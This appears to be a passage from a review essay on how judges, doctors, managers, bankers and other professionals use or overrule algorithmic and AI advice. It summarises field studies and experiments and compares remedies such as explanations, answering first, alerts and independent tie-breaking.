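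In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the algorithm would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened young people's sentences. Whether the judges improved outcomes by departing from it therefore depends partly on how much one values leniency for the young, a value judgment that measuring accuracy cannot settle.

### Hiring managers and child-welfare workers

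Employers also cannot see how the applicants they reject would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers stayed about 15 per cent longer after the change. Managers could still hire against the test's recommendations, and the study compared managers who had similar applicants but overruled the test more or less often. Angelova and colleagues note that the managers who overruled it most ended up with worse hires.

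If managers had overruled the test mainly because of private information, those who overruled it most should have hired better people. The result suggests that many overruled it because of bias or error, though not every exception was necessarily a mistake.

Overruling the algorithm seems to have helped in child welfare. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had led the software to calculate some risk scores from wrong data. The researchers worked out what the scores should have been and compared how workers responded to right and wrong ones. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

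The workers could look at a family's records themselves, which the hiring managers may not have been able to do for applicants, so a score based on missing or wrong data could look odd to them. This is good evidence that people can catch a faulty calculation. It is weaker evidence on whether they can improve on a correctly calculated score, and it doesn't directly show whether children were safer as a result.

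### Doctors with AI predictions and chatbots

Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's history. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions made correct decisions more likely on average only when the radiologists also had the patient's history.

The radiologists made two mistakes when they combined the AI's predictions with their own. They gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. The second mistake is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues modelled. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, hospitals would usually do better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

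Doctors normally have to ask a chatbot for advice, rather than being given a recommendation to accept or reject. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76 per cent for doctors with the chatbot and 74 per cent for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

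The doctors may have rejected good advice, or they may have asked poor questions. When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they gave it the whole case with a carefully written prompt. A doctor who typed in one symptom would have got a less useful answer. The gap therefore doesn't show how much good advice the doctors overruled.

Results were better in a second randomised trial, published in 2025, in which Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases about treating and managing patients rather than diagnosing them. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about as high as GPT-4 alone. They also spent longer on each case, so both the extra thought and the advice may have helped.

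Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits by real patients to 15 clinics in Nairobi. A system that used OpenAI's GPT-4o checked clinicians' work in the background and warned them of possible mistakes, and they could ignore its warnings. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records judged that clinicians with the system made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups.

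The system in Nairobi may have worked partly because it did not depend on clinicians knowing when to ask for help. But OpenAI took part in the study, and the reviewers judged written records, which clinicians can improve without treating patients any better. All these trials used models that companies have since replaced.

### Bankers, their customers and professional investors

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* studied how advice passes from an AI through a professional to a customer. The experiment took place at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained an AI on over a million past loans, and it predicted defaults correctly 73 per cent of the time. Twenty-seven bankers then each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's risk ratings and gave their final recommendations. They earned €10 for a correct recommendation.

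The bankers moved towards the AI's ratings after seeing them, but their final recommendations still differed from the AI's 30 per cent of the time. Overall, their final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The bankers had seen the same seven facts about each loan as the AI, so they had little private information to help them improve on its ratings.

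In the second stage, 130 customers decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, received advice and decided again. Some heard that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. On the four loans where both sources gave the same advice, customers' final decisions matched it 68.3 per cent of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79.2 per cent when it came from the banker and the AI.

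A third group got the banker's advice without hearing that an AI had helped. These customers followed it about as much as those who knew about the AI. This suggests that customers felt better about following advice when a person was involved, and did not think the combination of banker and AI was especially accurate. The effect was stronger for riskier loans.

A professional can therefore make an algorithm's advice more valuable without improving it, if customers would otherwise ignore good advice. In this experiment, customers who relied more on the advice earned more, but seven of the ten recommendations were right, whichever source gave them. If the AI had been wrong more often than the customers, a reassuring banker could have cost them money by encouraging them to rely on it.

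Professional investors may also respond differently to an AI's advice depending on whether it favours investing. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports two randomised experiments, a field study and interviews with investment experts. Advice from an AI had a significant effect on the experts when it was against investing, but not when it was in favour. They did not show this asymmetry with advice from people. The experts thought an AI could spot a weakness in the facts and figures, but doubted that it could recognise a good investment, which also takes experience that is hard to put into words. Advice in favour prompted them to examine the investment themselves, and they often reached a different view.

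An investor who accepts only an AI's negative advice can end up more cautious than either would be alone. Suppose she likes 40 of 100 companies and the AI recommends 40, but only 25 are on both lists. If she drops the 15 that the AI advises against and ignores the 15 others it recommends, she will invest in 25. That could be sensible if bad investments are very costly, but it would waste much of the AI's advice if its positive recommendations were as reliable as its negative ones.

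### Blame, liability and workload

A professional who makes a bad decision may have to answer for it, and a recommendation can give her something else to blame. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. The state also introduced a risk score for sex offenders that could lengthen recommended sentences but not shorten them, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection, so they felt safer being lenient.

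Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found stronger evidence for this in Kentucky. Before June 2011, judges there could see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. A new policy then recommended that they not set money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk. The algorithm still calculated risk the same way, so the recommendation added no information about the defendant.

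Decisions not to set money bail rose by 50 per cent in the low- and moderate-risk cases. Part of the rise could be because the policy also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which they had previously used in only about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges had little need for an algorithm to identify them as low risk.

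Albright observed the judges' decisions but not their reasons, so the results fit more than one explanation. Judges may have expected less blame for a mistake if they had followed a recommendation. Or they may have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted and gone along with it.

Public scrutiny can also make judges more likely to follow harsher recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct changed little, so relying more on the algorithm did not make the judges' decisions noticeably more accurate.

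Legal liability might seem likely to have the same effect, but it depends on what the law holds people liable for. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models a doctor who can either quickly confirm an AI's diagnosis or make her own. The model assumes that she is right 90 per cent of the time if she confirms and 95 per cent if she works independently, and that an error costs 2,000. Working independently therefore saves an average of 100 per patient (5 per cent of 2,000), but it takes extra effort that the doctor values at 60. If she pays a share θ of the cost of errors, she will work independently only if

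100 × θ > 60

or when she bears more than 60 per cent of the cost. If errors cost twice as much, 30 per cent is enough. In this model, greater liability makes doctors rely less on the AI.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that the doctor is more accurate without the AI. If confirming the AI's diagnosis were easier and more accurate, she would do so whatever share of the cost she had to pay. In the model, she is also equally liable for an error whether or not she followed the AI. But if a court were more likely to find her negligent for overruling a correct diagnosis than for following a wrong one, liability would push her to follow the AI even when she had good reason to doubt it.

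Heavy workloads also encourage professionals to follow the algorithm. Xiao assumes that a doctor can see 12 patients an hour by confirming the AI's diagnoses and six by working independently. If 50 patients arrive each hour, the service needs at least five doctors confirming diagnoses, or nine working independently, to keep the queue from growing. A manager who employs only five has in effect decided that doctors won't check the AI's work, even if the rules require it. These numbers are assumed, but the problem applies wherever an employer relies on professionals to catch errors and gives them no time to do so.

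### Why field results differ from online experiments

Participants in online experiments usually read the same short list of relevant facts that the algorithm uses, so they have little reason to overrule an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. A judge may also have police reports, statements from victims and whatever else happens in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that a short list makes people look better at prediction than they would be in practice, because it removes distractions. But it also leaves out any extra information that could justify overruling the algorithm.

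Judges also get less feedback than participants in some experiments. In an online experiment by Dressel and Farid (2018), people with no legal training predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial algorithm, but they learned the correct answer after each prediction. People did considerably worse in later experiments without immediate feedback. A judge may wait months to learn what a released defendant did, and will never learn what a detained one would have done.

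Experimenters also tend to choose an algorithm that clearly outperforms the participants, as Dietvorst and colleagues did, whereas the tools used in courts are often weak. A review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi covered six tools for predicting misconduct before trial. Given one defendant who will commit misconduct and one who won't, these tools score the first higher between 64 and 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Even perfect use of such a tool might improve decisions only modestly.

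Professionals also have goals and careers, while online participants usually earn a small bonus for accuracy. An hour-long experiment can't show how a judge's reliance on a tool changes as she gets used to it. In Virginia, judges appeared to use the risk scores less over time, which suggests that they didn't find the scores very helpful.

Advice sometimes has similar effects in online experiments and in real courts. Online participants in an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) changed 7 per cent of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice, which is close to the 5.6-point rise in agreement in Dane County. Green and Chen (2019) found that advice made online participants more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm. Evidence of similar gains in real courts is weak. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) found small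 reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges show no sign of relying too much on these tools, because they overrule them so often. Frequent overrides are some reassurance that judges don't follow an algorithm without thinking, but they don't rule out automation bias. A judge can overrule an algorithm too often and still follow it in some cases where the file shows that it is wrong. The judges in Angelova's study overruled more than half of the recommendations to detain, and most of them did worse than the algorithm.

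## Ways of presenting and combining advice

A court or hospital that leaves the final decision to a person can still change how that person receives an algorithm's advice. It can explain the advice, let the person adjust it, ask for the person's own answer before showing it, or collect the two answers separately and combine them. Most of these arrangements change how often people follow advice, but that does not necessarily improve their decisions.

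As before, let A be the number of disagreements in which only the algorithm is right, and P the number in which only the person is. If an arrangement raises the share of right advice she accepts by x, and the share of wrong advice she accepts by y, then

change in right decisions = xA − yP

Suppose A is 20 and P is 10, and the arrangement makes her 10 percentage points more likely to accept advice of either kind. She gains two right decisions and loses one. If A were 10 and P were 20, she would gain one and lose two. An arrangement that only raises reliance therefore helps people who are less accurate than the algorithm and harms those who are more accurate.

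### Making people more willing to use an algorithm

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast students' percentile ranks on a standardised test, using either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect model. Only about a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. About as many chose the model when the limit was 2 percentiles as when it was 10. People who could adjust the model's forecasts were also more accurate, because more of them used the model.

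The cost is that people may adjust a good forecast in the wrong direction. A limit on the adjustment also limits this cost, since moving a forecast by at most k points can add at most k points to its error. In Dietvorst's earlier admissions task, the model missed by about 22 percentiles and people by about 27. If a third of people used that model unchanged, the average error for the whole group would be

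22 × 1/3 + 27 × 2/3 = 25.3

If three quarters used it with a limit of 2 percentiles, and every adjustment went the full distance in the wrong direction, the average would be

24 × 3/4 + 27 × 1/4 = 24.8

Even the worst possible adjustments would leave the group slightly better off. With a limit of 10, however, the worst case is 30.8, so the benefit depends on people adjusting sensibly. But a limit of 2 leaves people little room to use information the model lacks, so it mostly just makes them more willing to use the model.

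Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experimental studies of remedies for algorithm aversion. On average, the remedies reduced aversion by 0.23 standard deviations. If responses are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person who received a remedy would have about a 56 per cent chance of being less averse than a randomly chosen person who did not. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations, or about a 65 per cent chance. Capogrosso and colleagues suggest testing two such changes further: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms.

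These figures measure reductions in aversion, not gains in accuracy. Neither suggested change gives people information about whether the algorithm is right in the case before them. Telling people that an algorithm is popular could increase their reliance on a bad algorithm as much as on a good one.

### Explaining the advice

An explanation can help people reject wrong advice if it contains a mistake they can recognise. For example, if a program gives a car a low valuation because it is old, someone who knows that collectors pay a lot for that model has a good reason to overrule the program. But a program can also give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. People who can't check those reasons may see the program as competent simply because it gave some, and become more likely to accept its advice, whether right or wrong.

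Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for this effect in an online experiment with 200 people (*Unveiling the hidden layer*, 2026). Participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw how much each fact about the car had influenced the AI's answer. The AI was originally right 98 per cent of the time, but the researchers altered its input data so that it was right for only half of the cars. Participants did not learn the correct answers during the experiment.

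On average, participants changed a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times in 12 and a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so this AI made them less accurate. The explanations made its reasoning seem clearer. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how this feeling of clarity was related to following wrong advice:

| Path from felt clarity to following wrong advice | Estimated effect (standard deviations) |
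|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through more trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through seeing the AI as responsible for the outcome | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

People who found the reasoning clearer seem to have been slightly better at spotting errors, but they also trusted the AI more and felt less responsible, which outweighed the benefit. Overall, they followed about 0.25 more wrong recommendations in 12 cases for each standard deviation increase in how clear they found the reasoning.

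This is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not how clear, competent or responsible the AI seemed. Someone who already likes AI may find it clear, think it competent and follow it, with none of these causing the others. Only the comparison between people with and without explanations rests on random assignment, and the correlation between having an explanation and following wrong advice was only 0.105. In a sample of 200, a correlation that large would arise about one time in seven even if explanations made no difference.

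An explanation in ordinary prose, like a chatbot's, also had no clear effect in a study of retirement savings. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on how their portfolio did in a simulation. After making a first choice, each employee saw one of two AI recommendations, and half also read a short rationale for it. The recommendations came from two versions of GPT-4 that had the same information about the products, but one put 60 per cent of the pension into high-risk products and the other put in 20 per cent.

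In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, people who saw the riskier recommendation ended up with 13.7 percentage points more of their portfolios in high-risk products. The recommendations differed by 40 points, so about a third of the difference carried over into final portfolios. Across all 11 products, 32 per cent of the difference carried over when the recommendation had no rationale, and 41 per cent when it had one. That increase could be due to chance (p = 0.179), though the experiment can't rule out an increase of as much as 22 points.

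In the pension study, the recommendations changed how much risk people took, but made no detectable difference to the return they could expect for each unit of risk. The AI supplied a persuasive rationale for each of two very different portfolios, so a persuasive rationale is not evidence of good advice. The study can't show whether a rationale helps people choose well, because the right amount of risk depends on the person.

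Explanations may do more good if people also learn the correct answers, although the evidence for that is still correlational.

### Answering first, forced checks and warnings

If people accept advice because checking it takes effort, a designer can require that effort. In *To trust or to think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) called such designs "cognitive forcing". In an experiment with 199 people, some had to answer before they saw an AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

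Later results suggest that answering before seeing the AI's advice is a partial remedy. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, it improved how often people relied on the AI, but not their ability to tell when it was wrong. Matschak and colleagues recommend that people record their own judgement before they see an AI's explanation. Yet their participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, and still gave up a correct answer in about one in 12 cases.

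Answering first can also make people reject good advice. Once people have committed to an answer, they have a position to defend, and in the experiments on egocentric discounting most then changed their answers little. Matschak and colleagues also proposed, but did not test, making people justify any switch to the AI's answer. A doctor with a long queue of patients might respond by switching less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. In the example with A at 20 and P at 10, accepting 10 per cent less of both right and wrong advice results in one fewer right decision overall, and writing the justifications takes extra time.

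A general warning that an AI makes mistakes has the same weakness, because it doesn't identify which answers to doubt. Warnings helped in Vicente and Matute's experiment, but their AI was always wrong about one kind of sample, so more doubt was bound to help. When an AI is usually right, a warning is more useful if it names the cases the AI gets wrong. Cabrera's notes named such cases. They helped with the birds but not with the difficult hotel reviews, where people had little idea of the answer themselves.

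### Alerts that leave the answer to the person

A system can flag a decision as important without recommending an answer. A hospital monitor might alert a doctor that a patient's condition is getting worse and leave the diagnosis to her. Because the alert contains no diagnosis, she can't copy a wrong one from it.

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared such alerts with full recommendations in chess, where computers are far better than people and researchers can measure the quality of every move. About 300 players from 55 countries took part, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked such moments as important but did not suggest a move. The players also played games without help.

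Recommendations that showed players the best move helped most at the moment they appeared, but on later moves without advice, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Alerts that a position mattered helped less at the critical moment, but players also played better on the moves that followed. Both kinds of help gave better results than none, so the later mistakes did not cancel the benefit of the recommendations. For expert players, alerts gave more than 70 per cent of the benefit of recommendations. Weaker players gained less from alerts, possibly because they could know that a position mattered and still not find the best move.

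Poulidis and colleagues think that recommendations interrupted the players' own thinking and left them less prepared for what came next. The recommended move may also have taken them into positions they did not understand. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out that a computer's best move depends on playing the best moves afterwards, which a person may not find. Suppose one move wins 80 per cent of the time with perfect play afterwards but 50 per cent for a club player, and another wins 70 per cent with perfect play but 60 per cent for the club player. An adviser that will not help the club player with the next move should recommend the second option.

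If players made the later mistakes because they had stopped thinking, an alert would keep them involved. If the positions were too hard for them, recommending moves suited to their ability could prevent the mistakes while keeping the benefit of a recommendation. A study could test this by recommending such moves and checking whether the later mistakes disappear.

Alerts can also lead to omission errors, because people may stop looking when there is no alert. The chess experiment used a highly accurate AI, so it provides little evidence about systems that often miss the critical moments.

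### Separate answers and a tie-breaker

In all these arrangements, a person still has to judge the AI's advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) test a procedure that avoids this, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also works without AI advice, decides between them.

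Suppose a dermatologist examines a photograph of a mole and judges it harmless. A program, working separately, also classifies it as harmless, so the case is closed after one human judgement. She then judges another mole harmless, but the program classifies it as cancerous, so a second dermatologist examines the photograph. His judgement settles the case by a two-to-one majority, and he can make it without having an opinion about the program.

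Berger and colleagues applied this rule to ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting manipulated videos and predicting rearrests. For each case, they tested the rule on every possible pair of people who had answered without AI. The rule was more accurate than a person advised by the AI in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, though in four of them the difference was too uncertain to rule out zero. The pooled advantage was 4.5 points (95 per cent interval 3.7 to 5.3).

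The second person had to decide in 20 to 49 per cent of cases, so 100 cases needed 120 to 149 human judgements instead of 100, which makes the comparison somewhat uneven. An organisation that can obtain 50 per cent more judgements could instead show everyone the AI's advice and get a second opinion on hard cases, but Berger and colleagues did not test this.

Their figures for disagreements show where the advantage comes from. The first person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in 21 of these and the person in 13. The table shows these numbers multiplied by how often each procedure reached the right answer.

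| Who decides when they disagree | Right when the AI is right (21 cases) | Right when the first person is right (13 cases) | Total right out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's answer | 34% | 80% | 17.5 |
| A second person, working independently | 71% | 47% | 21.0 |
| Nobody: the AI's answer always stands | 100% | 0% | 21.0 |

People who answered first and then saw the AI's answer usually kept their own. This protected them from the AI's mistakes, but they also rejected two thirds of its useful corrections. The second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI twice as often as they did when it was right, but caught its mistakes less than half the time, probably because cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too.

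On these rounded averages, the tie-breaker does no better than following the AI every time. The procedure therefore improves on advice mainly by making more use of an AI that was right 77 per cent of the time, which does not by itself amount to human–AI synergy. The procedure may still be useful where the law or common sense requires a person to agree to every decision, because at least one person always does.

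The average also doesn't show which mistakes the procedure makes. It found more of the positive cases, such as cancers, in all ten datasets, but was better at recognising negative cases, such as harmless moles, in only half of them. A clinic that worries mostly about needless surgery would therefore value it less than one that worries about missed cancers.

How well the procedure works depends heavily on who breaks the tie. When the first person was from the least accurate third, the procedure beat AI advice by 17 points with a tie-breaker from the most accurate third, but did 1 point worse than AI advice with a tie-breaker from the least accurate third. A hospital could therefore have trainees answer first and bring in senior doctors only for disagreements.

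Four of the datasets also included people who had seen explanations, in 16 experimental conditions. The tie-breaking procedure did better in 11 of these, about equally well in two and worse in three. However, three of the 11 were not fair comparisons, because people had seen highlighted words or similar examples but not the AI's answer. All three of the worse results were on the fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51 per cent of the time, so a tie-breaker would be close to guessing and would reject about half of the AI's corrections.

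Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had already given, so nobody used the procedure to make a real decision. In a clinic, the first doctor might take less care if she knew that a colleague would settle any disagreement, and the second might judge cases differently because he would know that they were all disputed. Berger and colleagues also suggest that working without advice would protect people's skills, which is plausible, but testing it would require a trial lasting months or years.

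### Choosing a remedy for the mistake people make

Like Guo and colleagues, Berger and colleagues separate how much people lean towards advice from how well they tell good advice from bad. They use signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Let h be the share of right advice a person accepts when she disagrees with it at first, and f the share of wrong advice. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal distribution, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, and smaller shares become negative. Then

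discrimination = z(h) − z(f)

bias = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

Discrimination is zero if a person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A positive bias means that she tends to reject advice, and a negative bias means that she tends to accept it. In the pooled data, people accepted 34 per cent of right advice and 20 per cent of wrong advice, which gives a discrimination of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63. They were poor at telling right advice from wrong and too reluctant to change their minds.

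The same model gives a rough estimate of how many errors each weakness causes. If these people were no better at telling right advice from wrong but leaned towards the AI by the best amount, they would accept about 91 per cent of right advice and 82 per cent of wrong advice. They would then be correct in about 21.5 of the 34 disagreements instead of 17.5. To get the other 12 or 13 right, they would have to get better at telling which advice is wrong.

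Underreliance can be reduced by getting people to accept advice more often from an algorithm known to be better than they are. Letting them adjust its forecasts does this, and so can plainly stating its accuracy. On the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87 per cent of the time, Berger and colleagues' comparisons imply that people who saw its answers with a statement of its accuracy were about 13 percentage points more accurate than people who saw the answers alone. That gain is larger than the tie-breaking procedure achieved in any of the ten datasets, and it requires only one sentence on a screen. The tie-breaking procedure also counters underreliance if the tie-breakers are good at the task, but it takes more effort.

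Asking people to answer before they see the advice, forcing them to check it and giving general warnings are suited to overreliance, which means accepting advice that one's own knowledge or the available evidence should lead one to reject. These measures make most sense where people are at least as accurate as the algorithm, or where accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting advice that would have corrected a mistake. Where people already ignore most good advice, the measures are likely to make decisions worse.

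When people can't tell which cases the algorithm gets wrong, the most direct remedy is to give them notes on where it fails. Alerts can help experts who can find the answer once they know where to look. If an organisation already knows where the algorithm fails, it can also withhold the advice in those cases. In the earlier example of 100 disputed moles, a hospital could let the program decide the sharp photographs and the dermatologist the blurred ones. Together they would reach the benchmark of 82 right decisions, and the dermatologist would never have to judge the program's advice.
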